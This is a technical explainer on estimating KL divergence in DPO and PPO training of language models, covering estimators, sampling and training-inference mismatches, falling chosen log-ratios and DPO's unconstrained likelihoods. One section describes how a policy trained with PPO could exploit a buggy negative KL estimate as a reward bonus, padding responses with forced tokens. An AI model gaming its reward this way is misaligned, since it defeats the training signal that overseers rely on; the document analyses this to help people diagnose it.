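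The calculation should use one total log-ratio per response. Treating every token as a separate observation makes the standard error too small, because tokens in the same response depend on each other. Several responses to the same prompt also are not independent evidence about other prompts, so it is better to average within each prompt first and then compute the standard error across the prompt averages.

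The spread of the log-ratios also gives a rough prediction of what their mean ought to be. If the log-ratios follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of $r$ is $e^{-m + s^2/2}$. This has to equal 1 if the policy wrote the text, so $m$ has to be $s^2/2$. Suppose that 64 responses have a mean log-ratio of −0.8 nats and a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 0.5, so the mean is only 1.6 standard errors below zero and might pass for bad luck. But a standard deviation of 4 goes with a mean of about +8, and the measured value is nowhere near it. (Prompts that differ a lot in their KL add to the spread, so the prediction can be too high. It wouldn't be too high by that much without some prompts having a large KL, which would raise the mean anyway.)

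An average several standard errors below zero is therefore reason to presume a fault in the measurement, which more samples won't fix.

### Using the whole next-token distribution

At every position, both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and $k_1$ uses one number from each. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose using all of them. For each position of a sampled response, their estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the policy's next-token distribution and the reference model's, and adds up the results:

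$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{RB}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of responses. This is a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, after a theorem in statistics: replacing a random quantity with its expected value, given something already known, never raises the variance and leaves the mean alone. What is already known here is the text before position $t$, and the random quantity is the log-ratio of the token that the policy happens to draw next.

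Every term is a KL divergence, so the total can't be negative. Amini and colleagues also prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$. If responses A and B in the example are single tokens, the estimator returns 0.0204 for every sample. For longer responses some noise remains, because samples pass through different contexts and the divergence varies from context to context.

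Amini and colleagues measured the KL of a DPO-trained model. Their reference model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on film reviews. They then used DPO to train it to write positive reviews, using preference pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens each, generated 4,000 responses per prompt, and calculated each KL estimate from 1, 5 or 10 of these responses per prompt.

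| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| $k_3$, on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The fall in standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. $k_3$ had by far the largest spread, and its mean was about half a nat too low. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing $r$, and the spread to the huge variance of $k_3$ on some prompts, where the policy occasionally writes a negative review to which the old model assigns a high probability. Samples that missed some of the rarest responses would also lower the mean, by up to a nat. These results are for $k_3$ computed on whole responses, so they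 aren't evidence against computing it token by token.

The deviations are so small because each estimate appears to average over all 512 prompts. If so, a single response has a standard deviation of about $0.16 \times \sqrt{512} = 3.6$ nats. Half its square is 6.5, close to the measured KL of 6.76, so the rule of thumb from the bell curve works well on this model.

$k_1$ also worked adequately. With one response to each of 512 prompts, its standard deviation was 2.4 per cent of the KL, so someone who only wants to track a DPO run's divergence at this level doesn't need a better formula. Sampling the responses from the policy matters far more than the choice of formula.

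Lower variance matters more during training, because each update uses few responses. Amini and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the same task five times with each estimator, and reward and KL varied much more between the runs that used $k_1$. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and identified those that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Of these, 76 per cent had been trained with the Rao–Blackwellised estimator, as had 95 per cent of those with a KL below 5. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one easy task.

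Computing the exact sum over the vocabulary adds more to memory use than to computation. The models already produce the full distributions, but most code keeps only the log-probability of the generated token. Storing 100,000 probabilities at each of 500 positions, at four bytes each, takes 200 megabytes per response and per model, so the code needs to process a long response in pieces. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a compromise that computes the sum exactly for the $k$ most likely tokens and samples one token to represent the rest, weighted to keep the estimate unbiased.

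### When the text did not come from the policy as scored

These results all assume that each token was sampled from the same distribution that the code uses to score it. Generation software often modifies the distribution before sampling. The average log-ratio is then $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $p$ is the modified distribution, as it is for any other outside source.

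Top-$k$ sampling, a common modification, restricts each draw to the $k$ most likely tokens. For example, at a position with three possible tokens, the policy might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the reference model 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true KL is 0.5 × (−0.182) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.693 = +0.047 nats. With $k = 1$, the first token is always drawn, so the $k_1$ estimate is always its log-ratio, −0.182. The policy moved probability from the first token to the third, but the third is never drawn. It is also excluded with $k = 2$, where the average estimate is still negative, at −0.114.

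Truncation can also push the estimate up. A policy of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) against the same reference model has a true KL of 0.027, but top-1 sampling gives an estimate of 0.154. The error is negative when training has flattened the distribution and positive when training has sharpened it, so a positive estimate under top-$k$ sampling is no more trustworthy than a negative one.

One fix is to score each token with the probability that the software actually used to draw it. Top-1 sampling drew the first token with probability 1, so the log-ratio is $\log(1/0.6) = +0.511$. This is a KL divergence, but for the truncated policy. It may be the right quantity to measure if the model will always run with truncation.

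A minimum response length can distort the estimate much more. The software enforces it by forbidding the end token, which marks the end of a response, until the text is long enough. Suppose the policy has learned to stop early and gives the end token a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives it 0.1. All other tokens together then have a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference model. If both models divide that remaining probability among the tokens in the same proportions, any token the software picks has a log-ratio of $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$ nats, although the true KL at that step is +1.76 nats. Over 20 forced tokens under the same conditions, the log-ratios add up to −44 nats.

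Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists both settings as causes of negative KL. As in the first example, it says that under top-$k$ the policy smooths out the distribution and the top tokens become less likely than under the reference model. But it reverses the direction for the minimum length, describing a policy that gives the end token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. If the numbers are swapped so that the policy gives the end token 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.9, each forced token has a log-ratio of +2.2, which inflates the estimate. The FAQ's advice to remove the minimum length is still correct.

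Some code causes a related error, without any special setting, by dropping the end token before scoring. In the same example, but with the end token allowed, the policy stops 90 per cent of the time, and dropping the token removes the log-ratio of +2.2 for stopping from the sum. This leaves an average of 0.1 × (−2.2) = −0.22 nats. The code should score every response up to and including its end token and ignore any padding after it. A maximum length can't turn the estimate negative, because cutting responses at 500 tokens, for example, leaves the KL of the first 500 tokens, which is smaller but still a valid KL divergence.

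Temperature acts rather like a soft version of top-$k$. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. For the three-token policy, $T = 0.5$ changes the probabilities to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If the code still scores the tokens at temperature 1, the average log-ratio is −0.047, almost exactly the true value with the wrong sign. At $T = 0.7$ the average is +0.003, which would suggest the policy had barely moved. High temperatures make the estimate too large, and $T = 1.5$ gives +0.086. Dividing both models' logits (their raw scores before conversion to probabilities) by $T$ when scoring restores a proper KL, but it is the KL between the two models at temperature $T$, not at temperature 1.

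The table lists these cases, with the average $k_3$ beside $k_1$. The last row is from the example with the end token, and the others are from the three-token example.

| How the software picked the token | Average $k_1$ | Average $k_3$ | True KL at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy, unchanged | +0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Temperature 0.7 | +0.003 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.047 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
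| Top-2 | −0.114 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| Top-1 | −0.182 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| End token forbidden | −2.197 | 5.803 | 1.758 |

The $k_3$ column contains no negative numbers, which is a drawback because its errors are harder to notice. With top-1 sampling, $k_3$ gives little more than a third of the true KL, and with the end token forbidden, it gives more than three times the true KL. Switching from $k_1$ to $k_3$ because the estimate keeps going negative may therefore make the curve look more plausible without fixing the cause. PyTorch's warning about text from other sources also applies to the policy's own text if the generation settings changed the distribution it was sampled from.

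Logging both $k_1$ and $k_3$ is an easy safeguard against sampling faults. The difference $k_3 - k_1$ equals $r - 1$, which should average zero for tokens that the policy sampled. In the table, the difference is 0.2 for top-1 sampling and 8 for the forbidden end token. A token-level difference several standard errors above zero suggests a sampling fault. A difference somewhat below zero is weaker evidence, because a correctly drawn sample can easily miss the rare tokens with a very large $r$.

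The Rao–Blackwellised estimator is less affected by these faults. At each position it uses the full distributions instead of the token the software picked, so in every row it would return the value in the last column. But the earlier text is still not what the policy would have written, so over a whole response the estimator averages over contexts in the wrong proportions. That error can also be large, and again there is no negative estimate to reveal it.

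To avoid these faults, Hugging Face recommends turning sampling on, with no minimum length, no top-$k$ and a top-$p$ of 1.0. (Top-$p$ restricts each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$, so 1.0 switches it off.) Temperature should be 1. If a run starts from the reference model, a KL estimate of zero at the first step doesn't show that the sampling settings are right, because every log-ratio is then zero however the text was generated.

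### Differences between generation and training software

Even with the right settings, the program that generates the text may not compute the same probabilities as the one that scores it. Most large training systems generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute log-probabilities in a separate training framework. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two can load identical parameters and still assign different probabilities to the same token. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) sorts the causes into numerical precision (including where in the calculation rounding happens), the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and the order in which they add numbers, which can change a floating-point sum.

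The differences are usually small but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that the inference engine and the training framework computed for one sentence from Qwen3-8B. Most tokens had nearly the same log-probability in each. But where the inference engine generated "The problem states that", the training framework gave the highest probability after "states" to a colon and a line break. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap per token was small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1 nat.

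The inference engine that generates the responses can sample from a slightly different distribution than the one the training framework computes for the same policy. If $\mu$ is the engine's distribution, and the training framework scores both models, the average log-ratio is $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The second term is the divergence between the two programs running the same model. The *training inference mismatch* page in the documentation for Swift, a fine-tuning library, describes metrics that log this term directly as `kl` and `k3_kl`, neither of which measures divergence from the reference model. If the mismatch were 0.0005 nats per token, it would lower the estimate by half a nat for responses of 1,000 tokens. That would make little difference for a policy 6 nats from the reference model, but the estimate could be negative for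 a policy that had just begun to move.

Rounding is not the only way for the text and the scores to come apart. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list several more:

- The engine may be running old weights. Someone who evaluates a DPO run can reproduce this by accident, by scoring responses saved from an earlier checkpoint.
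- The engine may report log-probabilities that don't match the distribution it drew from, for example because of top-$p$ sampling.
- Converting generated tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. Passing the token numbers straight to the scoring code prevents this.
- Filtering responses by reward, or putting off the long ones, changes which responses end up in the batch.

Once the other causes are ruled out, old weights and numerical differences remain. Li and colleagues find that the numerical gap stays roughly constant through training, while the gap from old weights grows with every update. They also trained Qwen3-0.6B models on mismatched text without correction. After 40 steps, models that learned from a low-precision copy of themselves had a KL from properly trained models about 13 times as large as the KL between two proper runs. For models that learned from old weights,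 it was 345 times as large. These figures measure damage to training rather than error in a KL log, but they suggest checking for old weights before looking for rounding errors.

A plausible KL curve does not rule out a mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared vLLM with a generator that matched the training framework bit for bit. In one vLLM run, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while $k_1$ and $k_3$ stayed almost flat. Both estimates compared the policy with a recent snapshot of itself, not with a reference model. Li and colleagues also report training collapses that did not show up in a KL measured on text from an outdated sampler.

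### The bonus for negative KL in reinforcement learning

In DPO, the sampled KL is only a measurement. PPO and similar methods also train on it. As Hugging Face writes, the total reward is

$$R = r(x, y) - \beta \, \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score and $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the estimate for that response. If a fault makes the estimate negative, subtracting it raises the total. The penalty has become a bonus, and Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning what the reward model is supposed to teach.

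Suppose a response can open in two ways that lead to equal reward-model scores. After the first opening, the policy is likely to continue at length. After the second, it would probably stop almost at once, but the minimum length forces 20 more tokens, each with a log-ratio of −2.2 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$, the bonus for the second opening is 20 × 2.2 × 0.05 = 2.2. PPO will make that opening more frequent, although the 20 forced tokens are probably padding. The bonus has no upper limit. If the policy's probability of stopping rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-ratio of each forced token falls from −2.2 to −4.5.

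This shows how the exploit would work, but not how often it happens, and the FAQ reports no experiment on it. PPO would not always find the bonus. Rewarding a forced token makes that token more probable, which by itself shrinks the bonus at that step. The danger comes mostly from PPO reinforcing earlier tokens that lead to steps with a bonus.

When the policy really sampled the text, $k_1$ can be negative without indicating a bug. A negative value means that the policy now gives the response a lower probability than the reference model does. Rewarding that response pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which is the purpose of the penalty. On average, the positive values on other responses outweigh the negative ones. *MDPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for models that generate text by filling in masked words, argues that $k_1$ may "artificially reward models for 'negative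 divergences'" and uses $k_2$ instead, but this worry is misplaced for text that the policy sampled. MDPO's preliminary experiments compared $k_2$ with $k_3$ and found little difference, so they don't test the claim about $k_1$.

Shah and colleagues show that, when the sampling is correct, subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the right gradient for the KL penalty on average. Subtracting $k_3$ does not, even though both estimators have the right expected value, and in their experiments on mathematics problems it made training collapse while $k_1$ remained stable. When the estimate is put directly into the loss instead, the gradient of $k_1$ averages zero, so it does not restrain the policy, and training became unstable at several values of $\beta$. $k_3$ also has a biased gradient in the loss, but it trained stably. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*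 (2025) reports that only $k_2$ trained stably in the loss, and that its gradient is unbiased although its value is not. The best estimator for logging KL is therefore not necessarily the best one for penalising it, and avoiding negative values is a poor reason for choosing an estimator for either purpose.

Offline DPO offers no such bonus, because its loss contains no KL estimate. If an evaluation script with top-$k$ sampling reports −3 nats, the number can mislead the person reading the log, but no gradient depends on it, so the policy cannot learn to lower it. Negative log-ratios on the dataset's responses don't reduce the loss by themselves either, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +10 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. Log-ratios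 of −90 and −110 give the same margin and loss.

The protection no longer applies if someone adds a sampled KL penalty to the DPO loss. Minimising $k_1$ on text that the policy did not sample in the exact form being scored lowers the policy's probability of that text, and the penalty does not limit how far it can fall.

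## Why the log-ratio of chosen responses often falls below zero

In many DPO runs, `rewards/chosen` starts at zero, turns negative and keeps falling, even though DPO is meant to favour the chosen responses. A negative value means that the policy gives the chosen responses less probability, on average, than the reference model does. The loss can still fall, because the probability of the rejected responses drops even further relative to the reference model. Much of the decline in `rewards/chosen` comes from how people usually prepare the reference model.

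### The forward-KL argument

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain the fall in a section of *From r to Q* headed "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO". They begin with responses sampled from the reference model, whose average implicit reward is $-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This average starts at zero and has to turn negative once the policy changes, because the changed policy predicts the reference model's responses less well than the reference model does, whether it has improved or got worse.

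So far this applies only to the reference model's own responses, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge. SFT provides the link to the chosen ones. It is common to fine-tune a model on the chosen responses first and then use the result as the reference model, and the original DPO paper recommends this. As Lambert's decomposition implies, SFT brings the model closer to the distribution of its training responses. After enough SFT, the reference model should write much like whoever wrote the chosen responses, and the chosen responses can stand in for samples from it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the approximation out for whole responses:

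$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

If the approximation is good, a `rewards/chosen` of −1.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ means a forward KL of about 12 nats. This value doesn't estimate reverse KL, which can stay small while forward KL keeps growing.

DPO sets no lower bound on the average log-ratio of chosen responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a DPO policy can satisfy a guarantee on how well it has learned the reward and still have an arbitrarily large forward KL.

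### The same training with and without SFT

Rafailov and colleagues compared two DPO runs of Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries (TL;DR). In the run that began with SFT, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected summaries both fell, while the margin between them grew. In the run that skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

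They report a similar contrast for contrastive preference learning, a related method for sequential decisions. On a dataset of bin-picking tasks, the implicit rewards fell after SFT and rose without it.

The formula for the reference model's own responses also holds in the run without SFT, so summaries sampled from the untuned Pythia model would have had a negative average log-ratio. SFT changed how closely the dataset resembled the reference model's samples. An untuned model predicts Reddit summaries poorly, so DPO could make them much more probable.

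The result is what we would expect if the argument is right, but it comes from one language model on one dataset. The comparison also can't separate the effect of SFT on the reference model from its effect on the policy's starting point, since they are the same model.

### How far the chosen responses can rise

If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of the chosen responses, the identity for mean log-ratios gives their average log-ratio exactly as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The second divergence can't be negative, so the average for fresh chosen responses can't exceed the first, however well DPO works. SFT on chosen responses lowers this limit, and if the limit reached zero, the average could only fall.

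An example with three responses shows how much depends on the reference model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss and finds that it adjusts the reference model according to the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the optimum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

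Suppose that A, B and C make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the chosen responses and 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the rejected ones, and that $\beta = 1$. The table gives the results, in nats, at the optimum for three reference models.

| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | Ceiling | Chosen mean log-ratio | Rejected mean log-ratio | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (matches the chosen responses) | 0 | −0.145 | −0.769 | 0.101 |
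| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 (matches chosen and rejected together) | 0.081 | +0.044 | −0.580 | 0.192 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 (matches neither) | 0.498 | +0.470 | −0.154 | 0.318 |

All three runs have the same data, margin (0.624) and loss, and each fits the preferences as well as possible. The sign of the chosen log-ratio differs only because the reference models differ. The run with the negative value has the smallest reverse KL.

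The second row represents pairs of responses generated by the reference model and sorted by a judge. The ceiling is always low for such data because, with only two draws per prompt, no response can be more than twice as common among the chosen responses as in the reference model's output. The divergence is therefore at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, that limits `rewards/chosen` on held-out pairs to 0.069, apart from sampling noise. A policy that moves appreciably away from the reference model will nearly always have a negative value, even without any SFT on the chosen responses.

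The ceiling applies to responses that the run did not train on, and the log-ratio falls on those too. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared an SFT model with the same model after preference training and found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses in a test set had dropped sharply. The paper calls this "counter-intuitive" and potentially harmful to generalisation. A fall only on the training set would be more surprising, because new chosen responses are closer to fresh samples from the reference model than responses used in either stage of training are.

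The chosen responses in the training set are also likely to get little upward push at first, for a separate reason. If SFT has fully converged on these same responses, the gradient of their average log-probability is zero. DPO's first update weights every pair equally because every margin is zero, so the upward pushes on the chosen responses cancel and only the downward push on the rejected responses remains. SFT usually stops well before full convergence, so a real run may start with some upward push, and `rewards/chosen` may rise for a while before it falls.

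### An average says little about one response

The forward-KL argument requires a reference model that resembles the source of the chosen responses, and even then it concerns only their average. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, therefore overstates the argument by summarising it as showing that DPO "inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response".

In the first row of the table, the policy raises A from 0.60 to 0.79, a log-ratio of +0.27. B falls to 0.20, a log-ratio of −0.42, and C falls to 0.016, a log-ratio of −1.81. Since A makes up 60 per cent of the chosen responses, most chosen responses have become more probable, even though their average log-ratio is negative. C is chosen only one time in ten, but its fall outweighs A's gain in the average. Because a few such responses can shift the average this much, it helps to look at the median or a histogram as well.

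Whether a response's likelihood rises depends on how the model already rates it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* compares how often a response ought to win against the alternatives in the data with how often the current model predicts it will. The update lowers the response's likelihood if the model overestimates it and raises that likelihood if the model underestimates it. A mediocre response that happened to win its one comparison can therefore lose probability once training takes the other comparisons into account. In the example, C is chosen in some pairs and rejected in many more.

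### Falls that SFT cannot explain

SFT on the chosen responses can't be the whole cause. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses, and the chosen token's probability fell even in models that had no SFT beforehand.

However, the likelihood of a chosen response can fall during training without taking its log-ratio below zero. Razin and colleagues report the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two training steps, and that probability had often risen a long way first. When they trained OLMo-1B, without SFT, to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" after 100 steps was on average 0.93 higher than at the start, so its log-ratio relative to the starting model was still clearly positive. These runs show that likelihoods can fall for reasons other than SFT, but they are weaker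 evidence about the sign of `rewards/chosen`.

Their later experiment, on training chat models to refuse unsafe requests, bears more directly on the sign. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell when the models had generated both responses in each pair themselves, and rose when the responses came from a variety of other models. That fits a low ceiling in the first case and a higher one in the second. But more than 70 per cent of the self-generated pairs contained two refusals, whereas each pair from the other models contained one refusal and one response that complied. Training on two similar responses can lower the log-probability of both, so the source of the text is probably not the only reason for the difference.

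### Reading a negative value

When the reference model has had SFT on responses like the chosen ones, a negative `rewards/chosen` measures how far the policy has moved away from the reference on pre-existing text. The corresponding divergence is forward KL, which is positive, so the negative value does not mean that a KL divergence has fallen below zero.

A negative chosen log-ratio doesn't prove exploitation either. The policy in the first row of the table has one, yet it writes A, the response with the best record, more often than before. In practice, quality can rise or fall as the log-ratio becomes more negative. On held-out summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first rose and then declined as the chosen reward became more negative.

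A policy that has got worse can produce the same number. With the reference model from the first row, a different policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.21 also has a chosen log-ratio of −0.145, but it writes A a little more than half as often as the reference model does. The margin would reveal this problem, because it is −0.39 instead of +0.62. The margin would be less help if the lost probability had gone to responses that appear in neither column of the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO after SFT lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", and that this could cause over-fitting.

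### Reading a positive value

A positive `rewards/chosen` means that the chosen responses have become more probable than they were under the reference model. On held-out data, this usually happens because the reference model predicted that kind of text poorly. A stronger model may have written the chosen responses, as in the Olmo 3 data, or the dataset may have a format that the reference model rarely uses. DPO then teaches the policy some of that style. Plain SFT on the same responses would also produce a positive value, so it is evidence that the policy has imitated the responses rather than improved its judgement.

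The ceiling must be at least as high as the held-out value. If the validation set behind the AlphaNeural results is a fair sample, the mean log-ratio of 20.8 nats means that the source of the chosen responses diverged from the reference model by at least that much. Fresh pairs sampled from the reference model could not produce such a value, so someone who believed they had generated the data that way should check which checkpoint and sampling settings they used.

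On training data, the policy may also have memorised particular responses, and the ceiling no longer applies. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities to guess whether a response was in the training data. A high ratio counts as a sign that a chosen response was in the data, and a low ratio as a sign that a rejected one was. The paper measures success with AUROC, which for chosen responses is the probability that a random one from the training set has a higher ratio than a random unseen one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

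For Mistral-7B trained on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the ratio for chosen responses identified training pairs with an AUROC of 0.80 under DPO and 0.52 under PPO. The gap between the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses worked even better, with an AUROC of 0.93 for DPO. The AUROC for chosen responses under DPO was only about 0.57 when the task was to write positive IMDB film reviews. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the easier task. Mistral-7B could tell chosen from rejected reviews more than 90 per cent of the time after a fifth of an epoch, so the task required less memorisation of particular examples.

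AUROC depends only on the order of the log-ratios, not their sign. It would still be high if training responses were at −5 nats and unseen ones at −15, so memorisation can be present even when `rewards/chosen` is negative. A single high log-ratio doesn't establish that the policy memorised that response, because the policy may have learned a general preference that favours it. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore compares the trained model with one that never saw the preference labels, and counts as memorisation only the trained model's additional success in identifying the preferred response. Length also affects the ratios, so *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) uses average log-probabilities per token in its version of the test.

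As a simpler check, someone with an ordinary training log can compare `rewards/chosen` on training pairs and on held-out pairs from the same source, using the same checkpoint. If the values are similar and positive, the policy has probably learned to predict that kind of text. If the training value is well above the held-out one, at least part of it is specific to the training examples, and the held-out value may already be below zero even when the training value is positive.

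## What the DPO loss leaves unconstrained

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so both can fall by the same amount without changing the loss. When they do, the policy must shift probability from the pair to other responses, but the loss does not determine which ones, or how far the policy ends up from the reference model.

### Two policies with the same loss

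Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The preference data contain one pair, in which A is chosen and B is rejected. C does not appear. The table compares two policies that training could produce.

| | Near policy | Far policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.06, 0.02, 0.92 |
| Log-ratio of A (chosen) | +0.41 | −1.90 |
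| Log-ratio of B (rejected) | −0.69 | −3.00 |
| Difference | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| DPO loss at β = 1 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Log-ratio of C | 0 | +1.53 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.105 | 1.230 |

Both policies make A three times as probable as B, so they have the same margin and loss. But the far policy answers C 92 per cent of the time, although no judge has compared C with anything. Its reverse KL is nearly twelve times that of the other policy.

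Every policy of the form $(3s, s, 1-4s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 0.25 has the same loss. Within this family, reverse KL ranges from 0.103 to almost 1.61 nats, and forward KL has no upper limit. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the general situation as one equation in two unknown probabilities. Both probabilities can fall relative to the reference model, and both can rise if the reference model gave enough probability to other responses.

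Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination". They point out that the size of DPO's update for a pair also depends only on the margin. Once the margin is wide, the update shrinks towards zero, even if both responses have become very improbable. After SFT, both responses usually start out far more probable than meaningless text, so their probabilities can fall a long way, and the loss does nothing to raise them again.

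The loss can even be lower for the worse policy. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss is lowest when the rejected response has almost no probability, regardless of the chosen response's probability. In the example, a policy of (0.01, 0.0001, 0.9899) has a loss of only 0.010, although it produces the chosen response just 1% of the time.

### Why more pairs do not settle it

The same freedom remains in a real dataset, which has many thousands of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show this in their paper on scaling laws for over-optimisation by writing the loss in terms of a matrix. They put the log-ratios of all possible responses to all prompts into one vector $v$. Each preference pair becomes a row of a matrix $Q$, with +1 in the column of the chosen response, −1 in the column of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The product $Qv$ lists the log-ratio difference for every pair, and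 the loss depends on $v$ only through $Qv$.

$Q$ has one row per pair and one column per possible response, so it has far more columns than rows. Many changes to $v$ therefore leave $Qv$ unchanged, and they form the null space of $Q$.

Their Proposition 1 shows that the loss has infinitely many minimisers that put probability on responses outside the dataset if some null-space change affects only responses in the dataset and every prompt has at least one possible response that the dataset lacks. The proof starts from one minimiser and applies a null-space change that lowers the probability of at least one response in the dataset. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities may no longer sum to one, so the proof adjusts the probabilities of unseen responses until the total is one.

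Rafailov and colleagues consider the condition on null-space changes the harder one to satisfy, and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. Their example has three responses and two judges who disagree about $y_1$ and $y_2$. The loss is as low for a policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) as for one with (0, 0, 1), although the second is strictly a limit because the log of zero is undefined. But lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in any pair by the same amount satisfies the condition, whether or not the judges disagree. Disagreement gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin, whereas with unanimous judges the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

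The near and far policies can both be exact minimisers in this sense. If four judges compare A with B and three prefer A, then at $\beta = 1$ the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\text{margin}) = 0.75$, which means a margin of 1.10. A thousand more judges with the same split would not help to choose between the two policies, but comparisons that include C would.

The proposition shows that bad minimisers exist but not that training finds them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem, a tree in which each choice leads to the next, much as each token does in a response. They first used SFT to train the network on the preferred sequence, then applied preference training on a single pair. DPO and two related methods moved substantial probability to some unseen sequences, while the probabilities of both sequences in the pair fell. So gradient training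 can reach such a minimiser, at least in a very simple setting.

### A penalty on labelled responses only

The KL-regularised objective is not the only one that leads to the DPO loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that it also follows from an objective with a much weaker penalty. For each prompt, the policy maximises

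$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, r(x, y) \; - \; \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, \ell(y)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$, and $S_x$ is the set of in-sample responses, meaning those in the preference data for prompt $x$. The ordinary KL penalty sums over all possible responses.

To see why the loss is the same, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. At an optimum, this must leave the objective unchanged to first order, which requires

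$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \, [\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]$$

The penalties on other responses do not appear in this equation, so dropping them does not change it. Substituting the equation into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss with or without the penalties.

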